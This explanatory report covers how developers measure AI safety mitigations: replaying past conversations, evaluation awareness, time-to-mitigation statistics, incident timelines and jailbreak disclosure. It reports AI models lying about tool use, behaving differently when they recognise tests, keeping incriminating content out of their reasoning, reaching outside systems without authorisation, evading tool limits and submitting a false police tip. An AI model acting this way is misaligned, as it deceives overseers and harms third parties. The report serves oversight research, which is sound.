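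The size of that improvement depends heavily on the baseline. The 0.38% comes from an earlier paper, which tested an earlier version of the filter. Cunningham and colleagues report a production rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, and the new filter's rate is only 32% lower than that. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, though the final system needed less compute and was harder to break. Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The two rates are probably close because dangerous requests are rare, but only a human check of the flagged queries would confirm this.

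A shadow deployment is a good way to measure overblocking and how much traffic a filter would stop. It can't show how users will respond once the filter starts blocking them, because nobody has yet had a reason to rephrase a request or open a new account. It also overstates the benefit if the model would have refused many of the flagged requests anyway, so graders should count only the flagged conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer. Unless an older filter stays on, every user goes unprotected during the test, which may be harder to justify than a small holdout.

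### Few published tests

AI companies routinely run randomised tests but have published very few that test safety mitigations. OpenAI has reported live comparisons for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, but one had wide error bars and the other gave no sample size. Both tested whether a new general-purpose model was less safe, and neither isolated the effect of a particular mitigation. No developer appears to have published a randomised holdout for a safety mitigation with failure rates and sample sizes for both groups.

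Outside researchers have shown that field experiments on harmful behaviour are feasible. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested whether conversations with a chatbot would change the behaviour of people who posted toxic comments in seven Reddit communities, which had between 464,000 and 37 million members each. The researchers worked with the communities' moderators and registered their plan in advance. The chatbot was the remedy rather than the source of the risk, but a developer could test a mitigation in much the same way.

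A developer that cannot or will not withhold the mitigation from some users can instead compare models on the same conversations. This removes the variation that occurs even while a single model is deployed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examined this approach using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

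## Replaying past conversations to isolate the model's effect

Deployment simulation gives a new model the opening of a real past conversation and records what it writes next. OpenAI developed the method to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. Developers can also use it to test whether retraining reduced a risk, because the old and new versions can answer the same messages. Any difference between their responses then can't be due to a change in who uses the product or what they ask.

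### From old conversations to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from the current model's traffic. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
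4. Researchers freeze the grader's instructions for each known misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's production traffic, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If the developer publishes the forecast, outsiders can check it too. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of its outputs would not violate the harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the product has other safeguards besides the model, but later measured 63 per 100,000.

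A developer measuring a mitigation should replay the openings of past conversations with both the old and new models. Comparing the new model's replayed answers with the answers the old model gave to real users would mix the effect of retraining with the effect of any difference between the replay and the real product.

Using the same openings for both versions also reduces noise. Suppose the old version fails on 50 of 100,000 openings and the new one fails on 25, including 15 on which both fail. Retraining has fixed 35 failures and introduced 10, so the total falls by 25, with a margin of error of about ±13. Two separate samples with the same totals would give a margin of ±17.

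### How accurate the forecasts were

The 1.3 million conversations dated from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a log scale, between predicted and observed rates across 60 forecasts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

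Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a better test. Where the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and OpenAI's challenge sets did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenge sets' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the challenge sets could not predict a change. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the challenge sets in 7.

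The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

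The replay correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. But over all 20 behaviours, its forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast implied the behaviour would become 85% rarer, but the observed rate more than tripled. If OpenAI had just retrained the model to stop calculator hacking, the forecast would have looked like proof that the retraining had worked.

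The evidence that replay predicts exact rates better than challenge sets do is also weaker than the main results suggest. OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, it replaced them with forecasts from an improved pipeline. The original forecasts had no statistically significant advantage over the challenge sets (p = 0.13), but the replacements did (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had put the challenge sets at a disadvantage, and correcting it raised the replacements' p-value to 0.047. Because they had seen the outcomes by then, they say the result should not count as confirmatory.

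### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. The researchers separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. If A is GPT-5.4's failure rate when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, B its rate when replayed on its own, and C its rate in production, then

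A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

The ratio A/B measures the effect of different inputs, because A and B use the same model and replay environment. B/C measures the mismatch between the replay and the product. Suppose A is 25, B is 20 and C is 40. The change in inputs makes the forecast 25% too high, and the replay environment halves it. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast 37.5% too low.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the production version. They have since fixed this.

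When a developer compares two versions in the same replay, an environment error cancels out of the percentage change if it multiplies both rates equally. It may not cancel if the versions use tools differently. A sensible check is to first replay the old model on its own traffic and see whether the replay reproduces its known failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.4. The replayed and live rates differed enough for OpenAI to call the pipeline "still experimental" and warn that some of its estimates had significant biases.

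Replay measures the model's contribution, so it may compare two models fairly even when it wrongly predicts the total rate in production, which only production data can show. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the simulated rate of forbidden sexual content fell by a third, from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000, but the live rate rose by two thirds, from 53.0 to 88.7. In the next comparison, apparently on newer conversations, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 100.3. Changes to the pipeline may explain part of that jump, but users may also have started asking for more sexual content. If they did, GPT-5.2 could have been safer than GPT-5.1 on the same requests while still producing more of this content overall.

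### How much rates drift under one model

The researchers also tracked weekly failure rates while the earlier models were live, excluding GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. A developer who compares the week before an update with the week after it could therefore easily mistake ordinary drift for a modest improvement. Large changes are easier to recognise, since among the quarter of behaviours that varied most, the changes between models were bigger than the drift.

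The study does not show that users caused the drift. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were live, so earlier mitigations may have caused some of the variation. Chance probably contributed too. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over their 14 weeks, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week, and its weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed.

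The researchers suggest that sampling only the most recent traffic might improve forecasts. For a before-and-after comparison, the drift is a reason to use a long baseline and to replay the same conversation openings with both model versions.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. It can undermine any test-based evidence that a mitigation worked, because retraining might teach a model to behave well only when a conversation looks like a test. The test score would then improve while users still saw the old behaviour.

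To measure how recognisable tests are, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The giveaways were often simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

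A model that recognises a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently because of it. But in alignment tests, GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in production. OpenAI researchers wrote in March 2026 that this kind of awareness had already influenced the results of such tests. Mitigations can make the problem worse, and a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reported that some alignment training had at least doubled a model's evaluation awareness.

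OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from a conventional test and a replay. The conventional test posed very hard hacking problems and included a honeypot, a tempting but unauthorised target that also contained an answer. OpenAI built the test after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in which similar problems played a central part. For the replay, both models continued the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

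| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot test: substantial attacks | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Replay: serious misbehaviour | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | 53% |

In the replay, serious misbehaviour meant actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The counts are small, and treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval for the fall of about 30% to 69%. The replay covers a wider range of behaviour in realistic work than the honeypot test, so it is better evidence of how much safer Astra is in daily use. Astra scored perfectly on the honeypot test, but it still attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking challenges that did not say whether internet access was allowed.

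In 41% to 51% of samples collected by Apollo Research, an outside testing group, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate depended on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Replay reduced this problem, but Astra's reasoning still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

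The grader may also have missed a larger share of Astra's failures than of Sol's, because it identified misbehaviour by reading each model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the grader caught 90% of Sol's serious cases, it would have to have caught only 42% of Astra's for this to explain the whole difference. A drop that large seems unlikely for highly destructive actions, because OpenAI says a monitor could recognise many of them without seeing the reasoning. A smaller drop could still explain part of the improvement.

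### What replay cannot measure

Replay tests only the model, so it can't measure the effect of banning accounts or limiting who may use a feature. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, software that uses the API, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone who deliberately misuses ChatGPT might well prefer a temporary chat, so the excluded conversations could differ from those in the sample.

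The method regenerates only one reply, so the user can't respond to it. If a retrained model refuses a request, a real user might keep rephrasing it until the model complies, but the replay would record only the refusal. The replay can also understate the new model's improvement, because each opening contains the old model's earlier replies. If the old model had already agreed to help with a fraud, the new one has to answer in the middle of a conversation that it might have stopped at the start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's forecasts, but those forecasts covered all users, so a determined minority could adapt without much effect on the average.

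New kinds of misuse are missing from old conversations for the same reason. If a new model can edit video, nobody will have asked the previous one to fake a video. Replay can still reveal some unfamiliar failures by the model itself. OpenAI's audit, run on past data, would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one example, and the behavior was fairly common.

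OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It suggests using stratified sampling to include risky conversations more often, but this would not help measure harms that past conversations never trigger. Challenge sets and deliberate attacks by expert testers are still necessary for catastrophic risks.

Tools make replay harder because the world changes after a conversation ends. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. It gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge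 then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them. Random guessing would give 50%.

### Replays by outside researchers

Outsiders without access to private ChatGPT conversations can replay public ones from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to look for a large change, but would find it hard to confirm a modest improvement.

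External researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which matters most for detecting dishonesty. Without it, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, though this increase was not statistically significant. In a separate analysis of more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. WildChat also did much worse on the six behaviours most closely tied to AI agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

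Because the WildChat dataset is public, Sheahan and Carroll could also replay 10,000 of its prompts with 15 models from four companies. Their ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. They caution that both methods may partly measure general quality, and that their grader, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models.

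An outsider who wants to check a mitigation this way needs answers from both the old model and the new one. Developers often withdraw old versions, so the outsider should run the prompts and save the replies before the update.

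## Measuring how long the risk stayed open

Comparing failure rates before and after a fix doesn't show how long users waited for it. If a developer takes ten weeks to release a perfect fix, users spend those ten weeks with the old behaviour. The usual measure of this delay is time to mitigation, the time from a stated starting event until the risk falls to a stated level. Companies often announce a time without saying exactly when they started and stopped measuring, and in a single incident that choice can change the reported time from hours to days.

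### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose an update makes a chatbot willing to write phishing messages. The table follows this invented incident from beginning to end.

| Moment | What happens | Hours since onset |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The update goes live and the harmful replies begin | 0 |
| First report | A user complains to the developer | 26 |
| Detection | Staff recognise that the problem is real | 48 |
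| Decision | A manager orders a response | 52 |
| First containment | A rough filter starts blocking some of the messages | 54 |
| Full fix | A retrained model reaches every user | 120 |
| Confirmation | New data show that the rate has fallen as planned | 288 |

Time to mitigation could run from any of the first four moments to any of the last three, so the incident has twelve possible durations.

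| Clock starts at | To first containment | To full fix | To confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 54 hours | 120 hours | 288 hours |
| First report | 28 hours | 94 hours | 262 hours |
| Detection | 6 hours | 72 hours | 240 hours |
| Decision | 2 hours | 68 hours | 236 hours |

The developer could truthfully announce that it acted within two hours, even though users could get phishing messages for five days and it took twelve days to learn that the fix had worked. Measuring from detection makes a developer with poor monitoring look especially good. If staff had taken a month to notice the problem, the time from detection to first containment would still be six hours. Measuring only until first containment has a similar defect, because the result is the same whether the first filter blocks one message in ten or nine in ten.

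Confirming that a fix worked takes longer when failures are rare. A developer that labels 10,000 conversations a day needs more than nine days after the fix to collect the 94,000 required to confirm that the failure rate fell from 5 to 2.5 per 10,000. Until then, the developer doesn't yet know whether the fix works.

Onset is usually the hardest moment to date, because the developer has to search old records for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then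 widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The fourth incident took about seven months to detect, so a table of detection times drawn up in July would have left it out. Every set of recent incidents is likewise missing those that take longest to detect, which makes recent detection look faster than it was.

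### Slow cases and open cases

Developers with many incidents commonly summarize how long they lasted with the median, the time within which half of them end. The median describes a typical incident well but can miss most of the harm. If 90 of 100 incidents last 4 hours and the other 10 last 200 hours, the median is 4 hours, yet the ten slow incidents account for 85% of the total time that risks were open. Halving the length of the slow incidents would reduce that total by 1,000 hours, compared with 180 hours for the quick ones. A developer should therefore also report a high percentile, such as the 90th or 95th, and describe the slowest cases individually.

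Incidents that are still open cause a worse distortion. Analysts call them censored, because their final duration is unknown but is at least the time elapsed so far. Leaving them out removes mostly long incidents, and counting them as if they had ended today understates their length, so either approach makes the measured times too short.

The standard solution comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share of incidents still open after t days:

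S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of incidents known to be open just before day i, dᵢ is the number the developer fixes that day, and the product runs over every day up to t with at least one fix. An unresolved incident counts toward nᵢ for as long as the developer has followed it, then drops out without counting as fixed.

In a hypothetical set of ten incidents, the developer fixed six after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20 days. The other four are still open after 4, 10, 30 and 60 days.

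| Day | Known to be open just before | Fixed that day | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 31% |

Among the six fixed incidents alone, the median time open is 4 days and the 75th percentile is 8. With the open incidents included, the median is 8 days, when the estimated share still open first falls below half. The 75th percentile is more than 60 days, because that share never falls to 25%. Ten incidents are far too few for a precise estimate, but leaving out the open ones clearly understates how long the risk lasted.

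The method assumes that open incidents are as likely to be fixed as others that have lasted as long. This is reasonable if they are open only because they began recently, but not if the developer has given up on them. A case that staff close as "won't fix" should therefore stay in the data as open.

### Adding up the harm

Even a correct time to mitigation treats every open hour alike. Cumulative exposure is the number of harmful events that occur while the risk stays open:

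cumulative exposure = Σ (harmful outputs per hour × hours at that rate)

Suppose a chatbot produces 100 harmful outputs an hour, and the developer can either release a rough filter first or put everyone to work on the full fix. In both cases, time is measured from when the problem is detected.

| Response | Calculation | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that stops 70% after 6 hours, full fix at 72 hours | 6 × 100 + 66 × 30 | 2,580 |
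| Nothing until a full fix at 30 hours | 30 × 100 | 3,000 |

The second response reaches a full fix more than twice as fast as the first, but it lets through 420 more harmful outputs. If the first response's filter stopped less than about 64% of harmful outputs, the second response would be better. If users learned to get around the filter after a day, so that it then stopped only 40%, the first response would let through 3,840 harmful outputs.

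The time before detection often matters more than the choice of response. If the problem had begun 48 hours before anyone noticed it, there would have been another 4,800 harmful outputs, bringing the totals for the two responses to 7,380 and 7,800. Noticing it a day earlier would have prevented 2,400 harmful outputs, nearly six times the difference between the two responses.

Real rates are rarely steady. A jailbreak can spread quickly once somebody posts it, so a one-hour delay on the third day may allow more harm than a ten-hour delay on the first. A developer can estimate the rate for each hour or day from a graded sample and multiply it by that period's volume of use. The resulting estimate includes the sampling and grading errors in those rates.

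### Evidence from AI cloud services

The best data on response times come from engineers who keep AI services running. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. It measures time to mitigation from the onset of each incident, which is the stricter starting point. The 75th percentile was about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May.

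Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the rise to the time manual work takes. Hotfixes (urgent changes to code or settings) took longest because engineers had to validate them, and 28% of incidents needed one. Rerouting traffic or restarting machines was faster, but staff did this in only about 13% of incidents. In another 48% they only watched, so the figures partly measure how long faults take to clear by themselves.

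The rise from 32 to 49 hours could also be largely due to chance. The three months averaged 52 incidents each, and with that many, the 95% confidence interval for the 75th percentile runs from about the 63rd to the 87th percentile of the recorded times. The researchers chose the 50th and 75th percentiles because they considered them more useful day to day than extreme outliers. Outliers deserve more attention when the incidents involve safety, because one very long incident can do more damage than all the others combined.

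A larger study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Incidents in generative AI services took 1.12 time units to mitigate on average, compared with 0.65 in other cloud services. Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit, but the AI incidents took about 72% longer to mitigate.

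Incidents ended sooner when an automatic monitor rather than a person found them, and when engineers had a written troubleshooting guide. People reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of other incidents. The monitors also raised more false alarms in AI services (11.0%) than in other services (3.8%). Engineers often chose a quick remedy over repairing the underlying fault. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents, but code changes ended only 7.6%, while rollbacks ended 15.2%.

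These associations don't prove that monitors and guides cause faster responses. Engineers tend to write guides for familiar problems, which are easier to solve anyway. Chen and colleagues also excluded incidents that were still active, so their averages have the bias that survival analysis is meant to prevent. This bias may be largest for minor incidents, which engineers often left open for long periods.

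Most of these incidents were also reliability failures, such as timeouts, crashes and failed deployments. Only 3.8% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined involved a faulty content filter, and some of those filters were blocking valid requests. Safety failures probably take longer to detect, because a crashed server returns an error code that a monitor can count, while a harmful answer is logged as a successful reply. A determined misuser will also look for a way around a repair, which isn't a concern when fixing a crashed server. The studies offer useful definitions and a useful case for preparation, but the repair times they report are a poor benchmark for safety incidents.

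### The GPT-4o rollback, day by day

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is one of the few safety incidents with a published timeline, though the timeline gives days and parts of days instead of clock times.

| Moment | What OpenAI's accounts give |
|---|---|
| Onset | Rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday |
| First report | No date; OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days |
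| Detection | "By Sunday" the problem was clear |
| First containment | New system prompt late on Sunday night |
| Full fix | Rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours |
| Confirmation | No published measurement |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post on Tuesday, April 29, that the rollback had started "last night" and was complete for free users. He hoped to finish it for paying users later that day (Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces the post). OpenAI published its first full statement late that night, according to VentureBeat.

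OpenAI described the Sunday prompt change as "immediate action", which is fair if the time is measured from detection, because the change came the same day. But the rollout had begun more than three days before this first containment and about five days before the full rollback. Both times would be longer if measured from the expert testers' doubts before release.

OpenAI didn't publish how often the model gave flattering replies, so outsiders can't calculate how many of them users received. They can roughly estimate how long users had the faulty model. Suppose the rollout reached users at a steady pace from Thursday evening to Friday evening, and the rollback did the same from Monday evening to Tuesday evening. Users then had the update for an average of four days: half a day during the rollout, three days at full coverage and half a day during the rollback.

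If the new system prompt halved the flattery from Sunday evening, it prevented the equivalent of three quarters of a day of exposure. In that case, about three quarters of the exposure that still occurred came before the prompt changed, mostly while OpenAI was watching the data, so faster detection would have helped more than a faster rollback.

OpenAI could show that traffic had returned to the earlier version, but it couldn't show how much sycophancy had fallen because it had no deployment test for it. It announced that it would add one.

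### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The next case lasted much longer, although the harmful act was a single form submission. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled in the form as though it might have information about a real unsolved murder.

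Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on Wednesday, October 7, 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cited a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the submission more than two months after it happened. If so, most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the submission, and the company told the police within about 19 days of finding out.

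The police department's records, rather than Anthropic's monitoring, limited the harm in this case. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have misled an investigation for weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed. For single actions like this, how soon the affected person gets a warning matters more than how soon the developer repairs the model, because a repair does not retract what the model has already sent.

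Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using URL shorteners to evade the limits of a webpage-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

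In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension will last until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026). According to Fortune, Anthropic also said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely.

The incident has at least two end dates, one for containment (the suspension) and one for remediation (the new training). Cutting off internet access should immediately stop Claude from submitting false forms during internal evaluations, but it doesn't show whether Claude has become less inclined to submit them. It also doesn't cover Claude's ordinary use, where some of the reported cases arose. To measure the full fix, Anthropic would have to test the retrained model on copies of websites that accept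 submissions without sending them anywhere, then keep checking after restoring internet access.

### Response time as part of the risk estimate

Some researchers treat response time as a condition for releasing a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The developer relies on filters, refusals and account bans to prevent this.

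The risk estimate has the form

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from each success. The integral is an attempt's average chance of success: p(t) is the chance for somebody who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. Safeguards reduce the risk by making people spend time evading them. If a task takes 60 days with an unrestricted assistant, and evading the safeguards adds 90 days, then the person needs 150 days to reach the same chance of success. Many will give up before that. Paid testers provide the estimate of the extra time by trying to break the safeguards themselves.

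The developer then simulates a disaster in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for any request. Risk rises gradually because people still need weeks or months to complete an attempt. In the example, it takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the rising risk, by improving the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access. The argument holds because one month is shorter than the three months it takes to cross the threshold.

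Response time is therefore one of the claims that support the whole case:

risk forecast for the end of the response period < threshold

A developer with the same model and safeguards could not make this argument if it needed four months to respond, but it could tolerate a threat that develops much faster if it responded in a day.

However, the three months run from the appearance of the jailbreak, while the one month runs from when the developer identifies the danger, so the developer has at most two months to notice it. Anthropic took longer than that to discover the Philadelphia tip, and about seven months to find its fourth hacking incident. Those were different kinds of failure, and a developer would presumably watch more closely for weapons-related jailbreaks. But these delays show that a safety case needs evidence about detection time as well as a promise about repair.

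Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and acknowledge that it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem. Their simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt. A well-publicised jailbreak might attract more people, and the threshold would then be reached sooner. The developer in the example tries to gain time by having testers search for jailbreaks throughout the deployment and by retraining its safeguards every 24 hours on the ones they find.

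### Legal deadlines

The laws now in force set deadlines for reporting an incident to the authorities but do not specify a number of days for fixing it.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice for these models, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for this reporting. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its own deadlines.

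| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

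The EU code's reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and SB 53's runs from when the company discovers the incident. A company that takes seven months to notice an incident can therefore still report it on time. Both also define incidents narrowly (SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks), so their deadlines probably wouldn't have applied to a false tip that ended up marked as spam.

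The rules affect repairs indirectly. Under the EU code, a company must send an update at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The European Commission can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents, and the state can fine them for violating that framework. If a developer included a repair deadline in its framework, the state could therefore enforce it, but the law doesn't require one.

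### The case for publishing time-to-fix figures

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade their severity, pass them to every affected company and publish statistics. These would include the time to fix for each model, so that outsiders could see how quickly developers fix known jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. In FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

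Some reports get no visible response. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A statistic based on confirmed fixes would leave this report out, but a Kaplan-Meier estimate would count it as open from the day he sent it.

Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but participants may not discuss their findings without permission, and Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has fixed. Anthropic opened a newer channel for hacking-related jailbreaks after the US government reportedly had access to Claude Fable 5 suspended. That channel allows publication once the company and the researcher have agreed on timing.

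Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working jailbreak helps people misuse it. Publishing aggregate figures avoids most of that danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to software security, where researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the vendor repaired it, then published. That time limit gives the vendor a reason to hurry even when no law requires a repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a clearinghouse could eventually provide the basis for mandatory deadlines.

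Google objects that jailbreaks are unlike ordinary software flaws and need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Each may be right about different jailbreaks, which is a reason to publish the spread of repair times for each level of severity instead of one average. Repair time should be counted from when the researcher sends the report, because a company could otherwise improve its figures by acknowledging reports late.

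A published deadline would also encourage narrow fixes. The quickest way to meet it would be to block only the exact prompt in the report, so the clearinghouse would have to test reworded versions before recording a jailbreak as fixed, and reopen the case if one of them worked.

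## Testing whether a fix covers rewordings and spares legitimate use

A fix that blocks only the reported request may leave the underlying weakness in place, so that people can get around the fix by changing a few words, as users of xAI's Grok did by naming a different garment. A broader fix stops more of these rewordings but is more likely to block people who have good reasons for asking. A test therefore has to measure both how many rewordings the fix stops and how many legitimate requests it blocks.

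### One wording or a whole family

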